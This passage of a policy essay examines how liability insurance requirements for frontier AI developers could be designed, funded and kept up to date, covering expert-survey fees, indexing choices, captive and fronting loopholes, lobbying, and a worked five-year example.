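Governments can pay for larger losses than any insurer. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act has the American government share the cost of large terrorist attacks and limits total payouts to $100 billion a year. Weil suggests a similar scheme for AI.

In the 2024 paper, Trout goes further and proposes that the government insure developers directly against losses too large for private insurers. Every developer that used more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model would have to join and pay a fee for each training run, based on the danger. If experts thought a model had a one in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, a fair fee would be $100 million. That is the same sum as in the first Hugging Face example, but every developer training such a model would pay it in advance, instead of only those that had a near miss.

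The estimates would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers, who know most about their models but want low fees. To encourage honest answers, Trout would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and answers that turn out to be more common than predicted are rewarded. For example, if the group predicts that 10% of its members will put the risk above a certain level, but 25% do, those 25% earn a bonus. In theory, people do best by answering honestly as long as they expect most others to do the same. Trout would therefore make sure that independent experts far outnumbered developers, and might ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee.

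Trout proposes spending the fees on safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more to projects with many supporters. Under the usual formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, it would receive $16 million, with the government paying $12 million of that. If one developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing. This would help fund research that benefits every developer but that none wants to pay for alone. However, developers could cheat by agreeing to support one another's projects.

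Trout acknowledges that both methods need more testing. A survey can combine what experts know, but if they all misunderstand a new kind of model, the fee will be wrong too. Because the fees go to research, there would be no reserve for victims, and taxpayers would have to pay the whole amount after a $1 trillion disaster.

Some losses are too large even for governments to cover. No arrangement could compensate for human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. Insurance, fees and punitive damages could only make extinction less likely, by giving developers a reason to be more careful.

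## How could a requirement for AI developers keep its value?

Trout's narrow insurance mandate would start at about $2 billion of cover for each frontier AI developer. In a footnote, Trout suggests that the amount might be proportional to a developer's activity, but doesn't work out how it would change from year to year. Updating the amount matters more for AI than for cars, because the harm an AI developer could cause may grow much faster than prices.

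### How quickly could the minimum lose its value?

Suppose the largest loss a developer could plausibly cause grows by 50% a year, while the law raises the minimum by 3% a year to keep up with prices. The coverage ratio would halve in

ln 2 / ln(1.50 / 1.03) ≈ 1.8 years.

If the law left the minimum unchanged, the ratio would halve in 1.7 years. Price indexation would therefore gain victims only about seven weeks.

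| Growth in the possible loss, per year | Time for the ratio to halve | Share of the starting ratio left after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Never | 100% |
| 10% | 10.5 years | 72% |
| 20% | 4.5 years | 47% |
| 50% | 1.8 years | 15% |
| 100% | 1.0 years | 4% |

The 50% rate is hypothetical, because nobody has measured how fast the possible losses from AI are growing. But indexing the requirement to prices would fail even if they grew much more slowly. At 20% growth, the ratio of the requirement to possible losses would halve in less than five years. Pennsylvania's unindexed motor minimum took about 20 years to lose half its value.

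### What evidence could show the real rate?

The possible loss depends on how many people and businesses rely on a model, what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. It could grow without any new customers if businesses gave the model control of bank accounts or power stations. It could also shrink if safeguards improved faster than the model's abilities.

A regulator can take a starting figure from ordinary software failures. Trout notes that the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack cost roughly $10 billion worldwide, and that the 2024 outage caused by the security company CrowdStrike cost tens of billions. Neither figure measures how fast AI losses are growing.

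Claims would be the most direct evidence, but disasters are too rare for claims to show a trend. A developer with a 10% chance of a disaster each year has a 59% chance of going five years without one. At 20% a year, it would still have a 33% chance. After five years without a disaster, a regulator would therefore have little evidence about whether the danger had doubled. Near misses are more useful because there are more of them. If developers reported 100 in one year and 150 in the next under the same rules, the increase would be unlikely to be due to chance.

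An agency could track the size of possible losses by estimating the cost of the same imaginary accident every year. Suppose a model fails for a day in every hospital that relies on it, and each hospital loses $1 million. If 1,000 hospitals used the model one year and 1,500 the next, the possible loss would grow by 50%. Trout recommends scenario exercises like those in the federal terrorism insurance programme, mainly because they make insurers consider dangers they would otherwise overlook.

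Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index of model abilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. But a model that scores 10% higher won't necessarily do 10% more damage. Measures of progress can also differ. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports an estimate of OpenAI's progress by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that "pretraining loss", which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training, has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Measures of what the models can do did not speed up nearly as much.

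### How do the designs compare?

No country has tried the following designs on AI developers, so comparing them means inferring from other kinds of insurance and from what AI companies have done so far.

| Design | Earlier failure it addresses | How someone could get round it | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled steps | Pennsylvania never raised its 1974 amounts | Lobbyists bargain for small steps | The legislature |
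| Index of revenue, users or computing power | California requires $5 million for driverless cars, however many a company runs | Developers change prices or how they count users | The legislature, or an agency that redefines the index |
| Yearly loss estimate by an agency | The trucking minimum stayed at $750,000 as claims grew | Developers withhold evidence | Congress, by cutting the agency's budget |
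| Increase unless the agency rejects it | FMCSA had the power to raise the trucking minimum but never did | Developers lobby for a rejection | The agency's leaders, one increase at a time |
| Compulsory reports of claims and near misses | FMCSA could not get insurers' claims data | Developers define incidents narrowly | The legislature |
| Limits on exclusions and captives | Kansas's offset rule reduces what victims collect without changing the minimum | Insurers pass the risk back to the developer | Insurance regulators, by approving exclusions |
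| Layers shared among firms | Victims of small trucking companies could collect little beyond the policy limit | Developers merge or leave the scheme | The legislature |

Scheduled steps work best when harm grows at a steady rate that legislators can predict. A law that doubled the minimum every two years would raise it by about 41% a year. If possible losses grew by 50% a year, the coverage ratio would take almost 12 years to halve, much longer than under price indexation. But if losses grew by only 10% a year, after ten years the minimum would be 32 times its starting amount and the possible loss only 2.6 times. Legislators would then have a good reason to repeal the law. Wisconsin's legislators repealed theirs over a much smaller increase.

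An automatic increase would spare the agency FMCSA's burden of proving that each change was worthwhile. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that, under a proposed framework for testing models before release, a developer could release its model anyway if the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, missed its deadline. Underfunding CAISI would therefore help developers. An automatic increase would take effect even if the agency did nothing, so delay would help victims instead. An agency whose leaders opposed the requirement could still reject every increase, but the law could make that harder by limiting each rejection to one year and requiring published reasons that a court could review.

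### Revenue, users or computing power?

Revenue is the easiest of these to check, because auditors already examine it, but it may rise faster than insurers can supply cover. Anthropic's revenue was about $2 billion a year in mid-2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 alone. A minimum equal to 10% of annual revenue would have risen from $200 million to about $3.3 billion in roughly a year.

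A developer might keep its measured revenue down by moving sales to a related company. The New York State Senate's bill S8828 prevents this by counting affiliates' revenue toward the $500 million threshold for a large developer. But revenue doesn't reflect the use of models that developers give away. And if the price of each task halved while customers doubled their use, revenue would stay the same even though there were twice as many chances for something to go wrong.

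Counting users avoids the problem of prices, but one user may run a thousand AI agents. Counting the tasks that models carry out would be better. Weil suggests following workers' compensation insurance, where the insurer charges a premium based on the employer's estimated payroll and corrects it at the end of the year. An insurer can check the payroll against tax records, but only the developer has a full record of what its models have done.

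An index based on size also does little to reward care. Owners of American nuclear plants paid the government a fee proportional to each plant's maximum power output. Trout points out that an owner could lower this fee only by designing a smaller plant, not by running it more safely.

### Why computing power is a poor guide

Lawmakers and campaigners often decide which AI models a law should cover by the computing power used to train them, measured in FLOPs (basic arithmetic operations). The Future of Life Institute's model bill, for example, covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs. Lawmakers could index the minimum to the same count, but recent gains in ability have come largely from better algorithms, which get more out of the same computing power.

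Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, including some that advanced the frontier, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). On LessWrong, backslashN noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that this count includes the later stages of training, although a reply suggests that Anthropic's largest models used more. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on the 10²⁶ cutoff alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers.

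A lower cutoff would soon be out of date too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models that took different tests on a single scale, estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model 15 months later with a tenth of the computing power, so lowering the cutoff from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would make up for only 15 months of progress.

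In the 2024 paper, Trout proposes a correction called "effective compute", which multiplies the FLOPs by an efficiency factor that a government agency would estimate. If efficiency rose sixfold in a year, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOPs at the end of that year would count as 6 × 10²⁵. This would deal with the problem if the factor were accurate, but developers would have most of the evidence about it because they keep their best algorithms secret.

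OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested using pretraining loss to help pace AI development. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, objects in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems, among other things. According to Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining results in Kaplan's data but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of abilities. A liability minimum tied to pretraining loss would hardly have changed across these models. Developers could also keep such a minimum low by putting more effort into reinforcement learning.

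Total computing power for research may be a better guide than the size of any one training run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

Doubling total computing power while labour stayed the same would speed up progress by 37%, even if no single training run got larger. When a developer rents its computers, regulators could check its total computing power against suppliers' bills. This would be harder with Google, which owns its data centres.

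Computing power and revenue are therefore better suited to deciding which developers must hold cover than to setting the amount. Even for that purpose, fixed cutoffs go out of date. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the House bill that would require licensed auditors, treats a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of property damage. As prices rise, $1 billion represents a smaller loss, so the definition covers more accidents. A fixed computing cutoff, however, covers fewer dangerous models over time, because better algorithms let developers build them with less computing power.

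### Can an agency estimate the loss?

An agency could set the required amount directly, as the FAA does for rocket launches. The agency would have to keep its assumptions up to date, which the FAA failed to do when it left the dollar value it assigned to each casualty unchanged for decades. The agency would also depend on developers for evidence.

METR's work at Anthropic shows how difficult that could be. Anthropic gave METR a high level of access to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. An agency working under the same terms could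 announce a loss estimate, but legislators and victims would have to take the figure on trust.

Weil and Arnold doubt that anyone can measure AI risk in advance well enough to tax it. A minimum needs less information than a tax, because the agency only has to estimate how large a plausible loss could be, and insurers can judge how likely it is. The estimate also doesn't have to be very accurate to beat price indexation. If plausible losses grew 50% a year, a price-indexed minimum would be too low by a factor of more than six after five years, so an estimate wrong by a factor of two would be a large improvement.

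Compulsory reports would improve the estimates if they included data on losses, payments and policy limits, which FMCSA lacks for trucking. They should also cover non-cash settlements, such as the computing power that Hugging Face wanted from OpenAI.

Developers will report fewer near misses if plaintiffs can use the reports against them. The law could keep the reports out of court, but victims would then lose evidence they might need to prove the developer was liable. One compromise would protect reports of near misses but not reports of incidents that hurt somebody.

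### Keeping the cover from shrinking

Even if a legislature keeps the minimum up to date, exclusions could make the coverage worth less. State regulators have approved most requests for AI exclusions, so a law that lists the losses every policy must cover would be harder to weaken than one that lets regulators decide which exclusions to allow.

A ban on captives also needs a rule about reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy for themselves. Without one, an independent insurer could sell the developer a $2 billion policy and pass nearly all the risk to the developer's captive, an arrangement called fronting. The independent insurer would have little of its own money at stake and little reason to inspect the developer. The law could require the insurer to keep, say, a quarter of the risk, or to reinsure only with companies the developer doesn't own.

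The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers. If each pledged $2 billion to a shared layer, victims would have $10 billion. If two of the companies merged, the total would fall to $8 billion, even though an accident would do just as much harm. The nuclear scheme has the same fault. A law could instead fix the total at $10 billion and divide it among the remaining companies, so four would owe $2.5 billion each. This would keep the full amount available to victims but make it depend on fewer companies.

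### Is the politics easier than with drivers?

Millions of people pay for motor insurance, and legislators can defend a low minimum as a way to help poor drivers. They would find a low minimum for frontier developers harder to defend, because a few rich companies would pay for the coverage and voters wouldn't see the cost on a bill.

But those companies would know exactly what the requirement cost them, as Uber and Lyft did when California cut their insurance requirement by 94% per passenger. They can also afford to fight it. Between January and September 2025, AI companies including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft together spent $50 million lobbying the federal government, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*.

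Developers also help write bills. Anthropic drafted a federal safety bill and shared it with a few congressional offices, according to a statement by its head of federal affairs quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). After the draft leaked in October 2026, safety campaigners complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic promised within days to revise it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Motor insurance minimums rarely get that much attention, so legislators are less likely to forget an AI minimum, at least while AI remains in the news.

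AI developers don't all want the same rules. McCandlish said the 10²⁵ cutoff might affect Anthropic more than most developers, but the company supports it. OpenAI backed an Illinois bill to limit developers' liability. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. This protection would end if federal law set overlapping requirements, according to the legislature's summary of *SB3444* (2026).

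A liability shield could make a minimum almost worthless without changing the amount, because liability insurance pays nothing when nobody is liable. Congress could also override a state's minimum. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026) describes a June 2026 draft that would have overridden some state AI laws.

An expiry date would be another weakness, because opponents could end the requirement by blocking its renewal. Trout's 2024 plan for government insurance includes an optional expiry date so that the scheme doesn't outlive its usefulness. A safer version would keep the old rule in force until the legislature replaced it.

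Insurers might support a requirement that brought them customers, though motor insurers opposed higher minimums despite the extra sales. Their support might not help much. Trout cites a study of the major American liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s, which found surprisingly little evidence that insurers had much influence on them.

An AI minimum seems less likely than a motor minimum to lose its value through decades of neglect, and more likely to lose it through a deliberate change in the law. This prediction is based on a few events in 2025 and 2026, before any legislature had adopted such a minimum.

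### Small developers and the supply of insurance

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that Anthropic's draft bill, with its cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOPs, would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports Sacks's view that leading models use about 10²⁷ FLOPs, which would make the cutoff one-hundredth of that amount. Anthropic's figures imply a much smaller gap for most of its own models. But Sacks is probably right that more companies will cross any fixed cutoff as computing gets cheaper.

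Insurance could cost a small developer a large part of its revenue. At a premium of 8% of the limit, $2 billion of cover costs $160 million a year, about a third of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million. Trout suggests making the required cover grow with a developer's activity. If the requirement were a fifth of revenue, this company would buy $100 million of cover and pay $8 million a year. But a small company can also release a dangerous model, and its victims would then have $1.9 billion less to claim. A shared layer could make up the difference, but large developers would then be paying for their smaller competitors' risks.

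Weil is willing to let high premiums stop some projects. If a company has to slow down or change direction because it can't afford the premium, Weil considers this a sign that the system is working. That is convincing if the premium reflects the real danger. But insurers charge more when they are uncertain, so a careful new company could pay for risks it doesn't pose.

The supply of insurance is a more immediate problem, because Trout expects cover to be scarce beyond about $500 million. A minimum that started at that level and grew by 50% a year would reach $3.8 billion after five years. CSIS warns that, for many American businesses, being unable to insure an activity is much the same as being banned from it. The law could require only as much insurance as the market offers, as it does for nuclear plants, and make developers provide the rest in other ways. If developers didn't have to provide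 the rest, the minimum would be limited to what cautious insurers were willing to sell.

Trout notes that courts in many places, including the United States, consider a defendant's insurance when they decide damages. Part of any increase in the minimum might therefore go towards higher awards for the same harm.

### An example over five years

The following requirement is invented, and so are the growth rates. It applies to each of five frontier developers and starts at $10 billion, which is half of a possible loss of $20 billion. The money comes from:

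- outside insurance and catastrophe bonds, which start at $500 million and grow by 30% a year
- pledges from the other four developers, each worth 10% of the requirement
- the developer's own money for the rest, held in a trust that its other creditors can't reach.

An agency estimates the possible loss each year and sets the requirement at half of it. If the agency does nothing, the requirement rises by 25%. In the table, the agency updates the requirement every year, and the possible loss grows by 10% a year in the slow case and 50% in the fast case. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

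| Year | Slow: possible loss | Slow: requirement | Slow: developer's own money | Fast: possible loss | Fast: requirement | Fast: developer's own money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20.0 | 10.0 | 5.5 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 22.0 | 11.0 | 6.0 | 30.0 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 24.2 | 12.1 | 6.4 | 45.0 | 22.5 | 12.7 |
| 3 | 26.6 | 13.3 | 6.9 | 67.5 | 33.8 | 19.2 |
| 4 | 29.3 | 14.6 | 7.4 | 101.3 | 50.6 | 28.9 |
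| 5 | 32.2 | 16.1 | 7.8 | 151.9 | 75.9 | 43.7 |

With slow growth, a large developer could probably keep up. With fast growth, a developer with $25 billion to spare, about what OpenAI had in cash at the end of 2025, would run short in the fourth year. It would then have to raise money, stop operating or persuade Congress to relax the rule. It would also have pledged about $5 billion towards an accident at each of the other four companies. A company the size of Cohere could not meet even the starting requirement, so the law would have to set a smaller one for it.

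Yearly updates would also be too slow in the fast case. The requirement would cover half of the possible loss when the agency set it, but only a third by the next update. The agency could reduce this gap by re-estimating the possible loss whenever a developer made a major change. Weil lists some changes that should prompt an insurer to reassess a developer, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to let anyone download a model.

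The pledges could fail when victims needed them. If an accident cut every AI company's income in the fifth year and none of the other four companies could pay, victims in the fast case would lose $30.4 billion of the $75.9 billion. The remaining $45.5 billion would cover only 30% of their losses.

If the agency published no estimates, the requirement would rise by 25% a year to $30.5 billion. That would cover 95% of the possible loss in the slow case and 20% in the fast one. Developers would therefore have a reason to help the agency with its estimates when the danger was growing slowly, but to obstruct it when the danger was growing fast.

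An automatic increase of 60% a year would correct this, because developers would want the agency to publish an estimate in both cases. But if growth was slow and the agency still didn't publish one, each developer would need $105 billion of security after five years to cover a possible loss of $32 billion. Congress would probably repeal the law long before then.
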